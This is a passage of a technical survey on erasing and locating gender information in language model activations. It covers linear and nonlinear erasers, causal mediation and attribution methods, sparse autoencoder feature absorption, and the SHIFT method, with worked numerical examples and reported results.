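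Gender and profession are correlated in the biographies, and the experiments on images suggest that such correlations are a large part of the problem. Avitan and colleagues erased 40 facial attributes from CLIP's activations. They measured the damage to the five attributes least correlated with the erased one, and separately to the five most correlated. For "male", the most correlated attributes included lipstick, heavy make-up and the absence of a beard. With damage limited to 1 point, MANCE++ had an acceptable edit for 39 of the 40 attributes when damage was measured on the least correlated attributes, and for 19 when it was measured on the most correlated ones in the same images.

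No method can avoid all of this damage. Suppose the erased activations are completely independent of gender in the earlier sample, which has as many women as men and in which 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A classifier that predicts profession from these activations must label the same share of women and of men as nurses. Whatever that share is, the classifier's error rates for the two groups add up to at least 60 percentage points, because the true shares are 80% and 20%. It is therefore wrong at least 30% of the time, even if profession was perfectly readable before the edit.

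*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) treats the general problem of how much information activations can retain once they contain nothing about a concept, and what perfect erasure requires of the data. It also provides an erasure function with a guarantee, but assumes that activations take finitely many values with a known distribution, which is difficult to estimate from a small sample.

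Linear erasure has a similar conflict. If each activation again consists of profession and gender, coded as +1 (nurse, woman) or −1, LEACE sets the second coordinate to zero and changes the first to these values:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Others | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The average for women is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the average for men is also 0, so gender is linearly guarded in the sample as a whole. But if you know that someone is a nurse, you can tell their gender from the number.

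*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that if a linear eraser keeps profession linearly readable, it can hide gender from a linear probe in the whole sample or within each profession, but not both. Hiding gender requires women and men to have the same mean. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and women and men have the same mean within each profession, m₁ for nurses and m₀ for others. The overall mean is then m₀ + 0.8(m₁ − m₀) for women and m₀ + 0.2(m₁ − m₀) for men. These differ by 0.6(m₁ − m₀), which is zero only if m₁ = m₀, and then a linear probe can no longer read profession.

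The paper's own method, TC-LEACE, guards the concept within each group but leaves in place what the task label itself reveals about the concept. In this sample, someone who guesses that a nurse is a woman will be right 80% of the time without seeing any activations. For a CV classifier that needs the profession, guarding gender within professions may be the more sensible aim.

SPLINCE guards the whole sample instead. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, where the method has the name SPLICE, require the projection P to satisfy two conditions:

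P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

Σ_xz is the covariance between the activations and gender, and Σ_xy is the covariance between the activations and profession. Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the activations least. In the nursing example, it places the four values in the table on a different line and multiplies them all by about 1.56, so a male nurse still has four times the value of a female nurse.

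This agrees with a theorem in the same paper, which states that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either. The extra condition matters when the classifier stays frozen, or when regularisation penalises large weights. A regularised classifier that labelled biographies as "professor" or not was more accurate after SPLINCE than after LEACE as the correlation between the label and gender grew stronger. When applied to the last layer of frozen Llama models, SPLINCE reduced reliance on stereotypes about as much as LEACE and retained more factual gender information.

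### Three other nonlinear erasers

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) also uses a projection, but trains it to make the whole distribution of women's activations match the distribution of men's. It measures the mismatch by comparing distances between activations within each group with distances between the groups, and this measure reaches zero only if the two distributions are identical. The method, LEOPARD, has trouble with strong linear signals, so the better version applies a form of LEACE first. The user decides how many dimensions to keep.

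Obliviator trains a small network, the encoder, to rewrite the activations while penalising any statistical dependence between its output and gender. It then solves an eigenvalue problem to decide which nonlinear combinations of the output to keep, and repeats both steps. A supervised variant also uses labels for the task, such as profession. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that too much pretraining can hinder erasure. The penalty detects dependence through smooth functions, and an encoder may learn representations too irregular for those functions to constrain.

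Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder together with a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into an erased vector z, and the decoder has to reconstruct x from z and the gender label. Because the decoder receives gender separately, z does not need to contain it. A penalty on dependence between z and gender removes gender from z, while the reconstruction requirement preserves the other information in x.

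The paper proves that if reconstruction is perfect and the encoding z is completely independent of gender, no other gender-independent encoding retains more information about x. The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the activation, which is not true for biographies. The paper acknowledges this, and also that training may not achieve perfect reconstruction or make z completely independent of gender.

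All three methods have results for BERT's activations on the biographies:

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

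The majority rate for gender is again 53.5%. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the rest from Simai and colleagues, who used their own probes, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little. The gap between 61% and 74% is large enough to matter, and it suggests that much of the damage from earlier nonlinear methods was avoidable, not caused by the correlation itself. On Llama-3.2-1B, the encoder and decoder kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but a probe could still predict gender 63% of the time.

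Avitan and colleagues likewise found that erasing gender with Obliviator did considerable damage. Obliviator did not reach chance in any of the 13 models within a 5-point limit. Their overall comparison with Obliviator is harder to interpret, because one table shows it within the 1-point limit in 13 of the 39 settings and another shows it within that limit in all 39. Neither they nor Simai and colleagues compared the two newest methods with each other.

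LEOPARD also shows that partial erasure can be useful. With 250 dimensions kept, a profession classifier was 70.1% accurate, compared with 79.5% on the original activations. The correlation between the classifier's advantage for women in a profession and the share of women in it fell from 0.84 to 0.13.

### What one kind of probe can miss

If a probe scores at chance, another probe or different training might still recover the concept. In the MANCE experiments on Gemma-3-12B, a new probe trained after LEACE predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy, exactly what always guessing the majority gender would give. After the covariance step, which only removes further directions, a probe reached 60.6%. A projection cannot add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed some that was there.

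The probe used to test MANCE is also weaker than the one MANCE erases against. It has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the erasing probe has 512 units and trains for 800 steps. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed protocol, not guarantees. A larger network or a different kind of classifier might recover more of the concept.

Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim in *TaCo*. Their method splits the activations into components and deletes those that matter much for gender and little for profession. They argue that this destroys the gender information, so that no model can recover it, but their test is again how accurately a small nonlinear network predicts gender. They also tried a cruder method, deleting explicit markers such as "he" and "her" from the biographies, after which RoBERTa could still predict gender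 with more than 90% accuracy.

Testing on the wrong data can also mislead. LEACE equalises the groups' means in the sample used to fit it, so a linear probe fully trained on that sample must end up at chance, even if the concept can still be read in new data. A probe trained on everyone together can also miss what is readable within a group, as with the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports such a case from hospital X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attacker who used only the activations did worse than one who guessed from the diagnosis, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

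### Stored vectors and running models

Most of these experiments edit stored activations and train new probes on them, which is the right test for CV vectors that an employer passes on. In a running model, the edited activation goes instead to the next layer, whose weights are fixed and may not use everything a probe can read. But that layer is nonlinear, so LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover it. Two ordinary neurons are enough to recover gender from the four points:

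max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂ − 1)

The sum is 1 for both female points and 0 for both male ones.

The next layer must also be able to use the edited vector. Obliviator may return a vector with a different number of dimensions, which cannot go back into the model. MANCE keeps the same number of dimensions but has to look up the nearest natural activations for every new input. Fitting MANCE took about eight minutes for gender in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

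Simai and colleagues also used their decoder to make the text of Qwen2.5-7B less toxic. Small reconstruction errors can accumulate if the whole activation is replaced at every token, so they decoded each erased vector twice, once as toxic and once as non-toxic, and added only the difference to the original activation. They made this edit just before the model's last step, where no further layers had to process the result. SPLINCE also did well at the last layer of Llama models, but Holsteg and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

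## How many places hold the concept

A model can hold gender in several places at once, across different layers, tokens, neurons and attention heads. There are far too many combinations of these places to test them all.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. At a thousand runs per second, ablating each neuron on its own for one prompt would take less than eight minutes. Ablating every pair (about 10¹¹) would take more than three years, and ablating every group of three (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶) would take half a million years.

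### Why testing one component at a time can fail

Suppose attention heads A and B each add 1 to the residual stream along the gender direction when a text is about a nurse. A later part of the model computes min(1, a + b), where a and b are the heads' contributions, and the model predicts "she" if the result is 1.

| | a | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
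| B ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two attention heads, a and b, each output 1 when active and 0 when ablated, and either alone is enough to make the model's result 1. Ablating one head at a time leaves the result unchanged, so neither head appears to matter. Ablating both and then restoring one at a time identifies both, because either head alone brings the result back to 1. But this second test fails if the model computes max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both heads are active. Restoring one head then has no effect, although ablating one would have changed the result. Self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation's effect, can also make a component look unimportant, even if the model has no exact duplicate of it.

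D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, found that zeroing single coordinates had almost no effect on stereotypes in GPT-2 small. The stereotypes came from StereoSet, a benchmark that covers gender, profession, race and religion. D'Souza scored each coordinate of the model's embeddings, attention outputs and MLP outputs by how much more active it was on stereotyped words than on others, then zeroed the top 100 of each type one at a time. On average, this lowered the likelihood of the stereotyped sentence by 0.03% or less, and in 41% to 51% of cases it became more likely.

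This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because the score is a ratio. A coordinate can score highly just because its activation on the comparison word is close to zero. One coordinate in layer 7 scored 707,766 for "gentlemen".

D'Souza also tried ablating a group of coordinates in the attention heads' outputs. A probe on these outputs could distinguish stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences with about 73% accuracy, and removing the roughly 400 coordinates that contributed most to the probe reduced its accuracy to chance. Zeroing the same coordinates in the running model barely changed how often it preferred stereotyped sentences. GPT-2 preferred the stereotyped sentence in 55.97% of pairs before the ablation and 55.85% after, where 50% would mean no preference. In Llama 3.2 1B, the share fell from 58.22% to 57.68%.

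D'Souza's explanation is that the residual stream carries many copies of the information. A probe on the token embeddings alone was 73% accurate, and information in the embeddings can bypass an ablated head. But the coordinates most useful to a probe may not be the ones the model uses, so we can't determine the number of copies from this experiment.

### How an erased concept returns

Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 tends to predict "she". Suppose that at layer 10 the gender coordinate is 2 at "nurse" and 1 at "said", because an earlier attention head has copied some of the information forward. At layer 11, a head at "that" takes half of its input from each of these two words, so it receives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If an edit sets the layer 10 coordinate at "nurse" to zero, the head still receives 0.5, so the model can still use gender to predict the pronoun.

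In GPT-2 and Llama, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so if gender information is erased at "nurse", the model can't restore it there from a later token such as "said". BERT can, because its tokens also receive information from later ones.

Erasing the coordinate at every token of layer 10 would prevent this copying, but a later MLP can compute gender again because the activations still encode that the text is about a nurse. If an MLP at layer 12 associates nurses with women, it will add a feminine component to the residual stream just as it did before the edit. An MLP can also make nonlinearly encoded information linearly readable. If it adds the sum of the two neurons from the earlier four-point example to the residual stream along some direction, a linear probe can read gender again at the next layer.

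In an experiment with images, a single edit had only a partial effect. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of people at work whose gender could not be seen, and asked models that accept images to guess "male" or "female". For one of these models, Qwen2-VL-7B, they computed a gender direction by subtracting the average embedding of masculine words from that of feminine words. They then projected this direction out at layer 16, only from the tokens that represent the image.

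| Occupation | "Female" answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

With only 20 images per occupation, the result fell from 13 images to 6 for nurses and from 10 to 8 for librarians. The change for nurses is probably real, but the drop of two for librarians could easily be chance. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also included a comparison with a random direction when they added a female direction, but not when they removed one.

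A model without any information about gender might still answer "female" some of the time, so 0% is not the right target for that answer. But it would have no basis for answering "female" for 40% of preschool teachers and no firefighters, so some of the association must have survived the edit or returned after it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues expected this, because one edit at one layer can't remove information that is spread across directions, tokens and layers.

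### Methods for locating a concept

Jesse Vig and colleagues adapted a method from causal inference to this search in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). In medicine, mediation analysis asks how much of a drug's effect passes through some intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables between a prompt and a gendered output. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, applied the method to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 5,083 sentences built from 299 professions and 17 templates. For each head, it works as follows:

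1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record b, the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".
2. Run it on "The man said that" and save the head's output at the last token.
3. Run the first prompt again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and record the new ratio, b′.

The head's indirect effect is the average of b′/b − 1 over all sentences. For example, if the model gives "he" a probability of 10% and "she" 60%, the ratio b is 1/6. If the swap changes these to 20% and 50%, b′ is 0.4 and the effect for that sentence is 0.4 × 6 − 1 = 1.4. For prompts about stereotypically male jobs, "woman" replaces "man" and the ratio is "she" to "he".

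Even this small model has about 770 trillion possible sets of ten heads. One shortcut is to take the ten with the largest individual effects, but this ignores how heads interact. Another is to add heads one at a time, retesting the remaining heads after each addition. This greedy search may miss both of the redundant heads A and B, because neither has much effect alone, but if it picks A, it will then find B.

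Chintam and colleagues compared mediation analysis with two other methods. Automated circuit discovery removes connections between components one at a time, as long as the model's behaviour on the task stays the same. With A and B, it would remove whichever it tested first and keep the other, so the circuit would work but omit a copy of the concept. Their own method, DiffMask+, trains a mask that randomly swaps many heads at once. The training objective rewards large changes to the pronoun and penalises both the number of heads and any other change to the output. Because the mask sometimes swaps A and B together, training can in principle reveal that they matter jointly.

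Five heads appeared in the top ten of all three methods, most of them in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the data, because the earlier attention experiments mostly tested how a model matches a pronoun to a person, not which pronoun it predicts next.

Gradient attribution takes much less computation, because it estimates the effect of every component at once. The estimated effect of replacing a component's activation a with a′ is (a′ − a) multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a. This works well when the output changes roughly in proportion to the activation. In the example with min(1, a + b), the sum is 2, so a small change to either head leaves the result at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the method misses both heads.

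An informal forum post, *Micro-experiment*, used attribution graphs, a related technique that traces how much each feature contributes to an output. The author compared "John was a young" with "Mary was a young" in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Gender-related features supplied 73.8% of the stronger contributions to "woman" but only 28.8% of those to "man". Slightly weakening the female features changed "woman" to "man", but suppressing the male features never produced a female noun. The experiment covered only one pair of prompts, but if "man" is the default in this model, as the author suggests, a search that tests only male examples could miss most of what the model does with gender.

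In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024), Lutz and colleagues compare weights instead of activations, using a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version of a model. They prune both versions, deleting individual weights that a network can do without, and use the differences between the pruned networks to select weights to edit. They then measure stereotypes on several benchmarks, along with the effect on language modelling. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe the method as reducing bias without significantly harming performance.

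This comparison can find two redundant components together if training changed both. But it finds the weights that differ between two specially made models, and the original model may hold gender in other places that the training did not change.

### Where studies place gender

In the encoder models that Zakizadeh and Pilehvar studied, including BERT, RoBERTa and JINA Embeddings, gender becomes harder to read from one layer to the next until shortly before the end, where it is harder to read than in a network with random weights. It then becomes easier to read again, and is easiest to read in the final layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that general linguistic features first displace gender in the models' representations, and that gender later returns. If so, someone who tested only the layer where gender is hardest to read might wrongly conclude that there was little left to erase.

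You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, place gender mostly at the other end of the network. They looked for MLP neurons that are more active on feminine, masculine or gender-neutral sentences than on the other two kinds. Their score combines the difference in average activation, relative both to its spread and to its size, with the difference in how often the neuron is active. They compared it with LAPE, an older method that selects neurons whose activity is concentrated in few categories. The table shows what share of the selected neurons lies in each group of layers:

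| Model and dataset | Method | Layers 0–5 | 6–15 | 16–25 | 26 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | New score | 47.3% | 23.1% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| | LAPE | 35.2% | 31.4% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | New score | 41.1% | 5.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| | LAPE | 40.4% | 27.1% | 14.6% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | New score | 78.4% | 8.7% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| | LAPE | 37.8% | 28.6% | 21.3% | 12.3% |
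| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | New score | 90.8% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| | LAPE | 32.4% | 22.8% | 41.9% | 2.8% |

The methods differ less in where they find neurons than You et al. suggest when they conclude that their method finds early neurons while competing methods tend to find later ones. LAPE, a competing method, also selects more neurons from the first six layers than an even spread would give, since those layers make up only about a fifth of each model. On GCGender, You et al.'s own score selects slightly more neurons from Llama's last layers than from its first. Another competing method, sNeuron-TST, takes a fixed number of neurons from every layer, so its results can't show which layers hold the concept of gender.

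To test whether the neurons matter, You and colleagues asked the models to rewrite sentences in one of three genders and masked the neurons for the other two. When Qwen was asked for feminine sentences on InclusiveGender, masking increased feminine words by 0.17 percentage points and reduced masculine ones by 0.04 points. Masking the neurons LAPE selected had a larger effect, but in the wrong direction, reducing feminine words by 4 points. The small changes are hard to interpret because the prompt already asks for the right gender and leaves little to suppress. They also depend on the settings. On GCGender, lowering one selection threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 turned a gain of 0.07 points into a loss of 0.07. The benefit was clearer to two human annotators, who judged that 94% to 99% of the outputs had the requested gender, up from 85% to 87%.

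These studies probably disagree largely because they measured different things. A neuron in the first layers can respond to the word "actress", since the embedding already contains the word. An attention head that moves gender information to the end of a sentence, where the model predicts a pronoun, can act in much later layers. A probe may detect gender in a layer even if the model doesn't use it there.

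The location can even depend on the kind of input. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL pictures, the association of image tokens with feminine words peaked in the middle layers and then declined, whereas with only the names of female-stereotyped occupations, the association with feminine words grew stronger towards the output. An edit designed using text might therefore target the wrong layers for pictures.

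### A name and a writing style

A prompt can also signal gender in more than one way. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One version had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and words such as "we", all of which women use more often, according to earlier research. Models generally answered this version in plainer and less formal language. In a further experiment, they added an instruction to sign off with a typically male or female name. The name did not significantly affect the complexity of the answers, but the style still did.

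Van Koevering and Field then trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. The probe for style reached 98.8% accuracy and the probe for the gender of the name reached 71.7%, both at layer 5. They infer that the model encodes the two in largely separate directions and doesn't let the name affect its answers.

The evidence for separate directions is indirect, because the probes' accuracy doesn't measure the angle between the directions. The tests of how names affect outputs also appear to have used GPT-4, not the Llama model that was probed. Oddly, both probes performed at chance on the token embeddings, which should already distinguish "maybe" from "definitely" and "Mary" from "John".

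The behavioural result still matters for erasure, because an employer who finds a gender direction by comparing applications with male and female names could erase it completely and still have a model that responds differently to the way women tend to write. Style is also hard to erase. When Van Koevering and Field shifted activations along the style direction, the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of shifts, which suggests that style shares this direction with other information the model needs.

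### Erasing at every layer

Researchers who don't know where a model holds gender can try to erase it at every layer. Belrose and colleagues proposed this in *LEACE* and called it concept scrubbing. Elazar and colleagues could only erase a concept from one layer at a time because their method, INLP, deletes so many dimensions. The LEACE method deletes few enough to be practical throughout the network.

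Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser to the first layer and apply it, then pass the edited activations to the next layer before fitting the next eraser. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model can fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

The earlier two-coordinate example shows how an eraser fitted to the unedited model can fail once an earlier layer is edited. The gap between the class means was g = (2, 1), and LEACE measured gender along w = (1, 8). Suppose these values describe layer 2 of the unedited model, where layer 1 contributed (2, 0) of the gap and layer 2 added (0, 1). After an edit at layer 1, only (0, 1) is left. The eraser fitted to the unedited layer 2 multiplies g by 8/10 and subtracts it, which turns the gap into (0, 1) − (1.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 0.2). This creates a gender difference in the first coordinate, where the layer 1 edit had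 removed it. An eraser fitted after that edit would have removed (0, 1) exactly.

Belrose and colleagues measured how much erasing part of speech, not gender, worsened language models' predictions. Erasing gender could have a quite different effect, because a model needs grammar for almost every word but gender for relatively few. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used scrubbing to remove syntax from models trained to translate and to parse sentences. Translating single content words from English to Japanese, which doesn't require syntax, became only slightly less accurate. This suggests that erasing a concept at many layers can leave unrelated abilities mostly intact, at least in models trained for one task.

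Scrubbing, like any use of LEACE, leaves nonlinear information in place. It also acts on every token, and Chintam and colleagues doubt that anyone would want to remove gender from all of them. In "My sister said that", for example, the model needs the gender of "sister" to choose the right pronoun.

### Locating and editing are different questions

Researchers often check that they have found the right place by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) examined this practice using facts instead of gender. Causal tracing locates a fact, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, by corrupting the name in the prompt and then restoring individual activations from an uncorrupted run until the right answer returns. The places it identified hardly predicted where an edit to the weights would succeed, and edits also worked elsewhere.

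The redundant heads A and B show how this can happen. When both heads are corrupted, restoring A alone brings back "she", so tracing marks A as important. But ablating A in the intact model changes nothing, because B still supplies the same information. Editing the later step that combines their outputs would work, even though that step only passes on what the heads supply.

A successful edit therefore doesn't show that its location was necessary or the best one. Chintam and colleagues, who cite this finding, fine-tuned only the heads they had located and reduced gender bias with less damage to language modelling than when they fine-tuned the whole model. But changing fewer weights might have reduced the damage whichever heads they chose. A paper by You and colleagues suggests that edits to early layers may be more effective because their method finds most gender neurons there. Hase and colleagues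 warn against this kind of inference. Testing it would require making the same edit to a similar number of neurons in other layers.

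## Switching off features found by sparse autoencoders

Most of the methods described so far need examples labelled for gender. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from unlabelled text instead. It builds a large dictionary of vectors, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. If one feature is active on women's names and another on the word "she", a researcher can switch off both and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

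### Training the dictionary and removing an entry

An SAE is a small network with two steps. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active in an activation x, and the decoder adds the features up:

f(x) = max(0, Wx + c)

x̂ = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b

Here vᵢ is the vector of feature i, scaled to length 1, and fᵢ(x) is its strength, which is never negative. Training adjusts the vectors together with W, c and b to minimise

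‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any one token. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and gave each SAE 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. They call the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct the error, ε(x), so that x = x̂ + ε(x). To ablate feature i, they set its strength to zero and keep the error, which gives

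x' = x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ

Unlike a projection, ablating a feature changes only the tokens on which that feature is active, and subtracts only what the feature contributed. This should make the edit more specific, but it can leave some of the concept behind. Suppose the activation for "nurse" has a coordinate of 2 along the gender direction. A "female" feature contributes 1.5 of this, a "hospital work" feature that points slightly in the feminine direction contributes 0.3, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error contributes 0.2. Ablating the "female" feature leaves 0.5, which may be enough for a newly trained probe to detect gender.

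In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Gender may also account for only a few per cent of the variance, so in principle the error could contain all of the variance due to gender. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors from the residual stream, they severely disrupted the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, so the errors clearly contain some information that the model uses.

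Ablation can also fail because an ordinary SAE doesn't allow negative feature strengths. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) point out in *AbsTopK* that it therefore needs separate features for "male" and "female". If a researcher ablates only the "female" feature, the "male" feature still activates on texts about men and not on texts about women, so gender can still be read from it. The SAE in *AbsTopK* keeps the features with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. In one example, a single feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman", so ablating it would remove both sides at once.

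### The "female name" feature that skips Lily

An SAE with few features may have one for female names, while a larger SAE may have separate features for English and Spanish female names. This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm as long as the researcher finds all of these features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem that is harder to notice.

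Suppose the model represents "female name" by a direction g and the particular name Lily by a direction l at right angles to it, both of length 1. The activation for "Lily" is g + l, and for "Emma" it is g + e. An SAE with a "female name" feature and a "Lily" feature can represent "Lily" in two ways:

| | Active on "Lily" | Sparsity penalty | After ablating "female name" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "female name" (g) and "Lily" (l) | 2λ | l |
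| Absorption | only "Lily", with vector (g + l)/√2 | 1.41λ | g + l |

Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "Lily" feature has absorbed the gender of the name, and the "female name" feature does not fire on "Lily". The encoder can easily do this with the weights g − l, which give the "female name" feature a strength of 1 on "Emma" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "Lily".

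A researcher who looks at the texts that activate the "female name" feature will see Emma, Sophie and many other names, and will probably not notice that Lily is missing. Ablating the feature then removes the gender information from Emma's application but not from Lily's. Ablating the "Lily" feature as well would remove her gender, but it would also remove the information that her name is Lily.

Chanin and colleagues first showed absorption in a toy SAE trained on four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE merged the two as in the table.

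They then looked for it in real models with a spelling task, naming the first letter of a word. The correct answer is known for every word, and "short" always starts with S, just as every Lily in the example is female. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". A second feature, active on forms of the word "short", represented the starting S instead. Its vector pointed only about a fifth as much towards "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but the feature activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much in that direction. Ablating it affected the model's answer for "short" far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's vector, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

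Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. The measure used probably undercounts it. It counts a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates, and it doesn't work after layer 17, because by then attention has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

The evidence for gender is indirect. A word always determines its first letter but not always a gender, since a name like Alex can belong to anyone. An SAE should be most prone to absorption where a word strictly implies a gender, as with "Lily", "sister" or "actress", and these are also the words whose gender is clearest.

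### Why a larger dictionary need not help

A larger SAE can have separate features for "Lily", "Emma" and "Sophie", and each can absorb the gender of its name. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption was more common in SAEs with about 65,000 features than in those with about 16,000, and also in sparser SAEs. The names that get their own features are probably the frequent ones, since features for those names reduce the training loss most. The general feature would then cover mainly the rarer names.

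Small dictionaries have a different weakness. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features break narrow SAEs. Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem either. In the spelling task, features in very sparse SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while features in denser SAEs caught more words but were wrong more often. None of these SAEs matched a linear probe.

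Geometry also limits which concepts a group of features can pick out. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study when all the features in a group can be active together on a concept's examples and on nothing else. In an SAE of the kind above, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several are active together contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the activation for a male name lies on the line between the activations for two female names, no group of features can include both female names and exclude the male one, however large the dictionary is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting is not a universal solution, especially for concepts that contain other concepts.

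A researcher can get around this limit by ablating a whole list of features, because only one of them needs to be active on a given name, but the complete list is hard to find.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. Its SAE arranges features in a tree and allows a feature to be active only if its parent is. A "Lily" feature could then be active only when its parent, "female name", is active too, so the general feature can no longer stay off when the "Lily" feature is on. The Tree SAE did as well as or better than earlier designs on measures of absorption and splitting. Switching off the parent may still not erase gender, because the training pushes both the parent's and the child's vectors towards the child's concept, so the "Lily" vector may keep some gender information.

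### SHIFT: letting a person choose the features

The best evidence that feature ablation can work comes from Marks and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were male and all the nurses were female, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

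This training set defeats any eraser that relies on labels. Here the gap between the average woman and the average man is also the gap between the average nurse and the average professor, so LEACE would erase the profession too. Their method, SHIFT, uses a person's judgement instead:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature, in the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep the important ones. This left 67 features.
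2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most, and at the words whose probability changes when it is ablated. Judge whether the feature has anything to do with the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, for example because they promoted female-associated words in biographies of women.
3. Ablate those features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

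The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column shows how accurate the classifier's answers would be as guesses about gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
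| 55 features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With SHIFT, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. Switching off the features a person chose worked at least as well as switching off features chosen using gender labels. Marks and colleagues tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

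The further training used biographies in which gender predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could easily have started using gender again if the information had still been prominent. Its answers agreed with gender only 52% of the time. Gender may still have been readable, because profession predicted the label equally well and may have been easier for the classifier to use.

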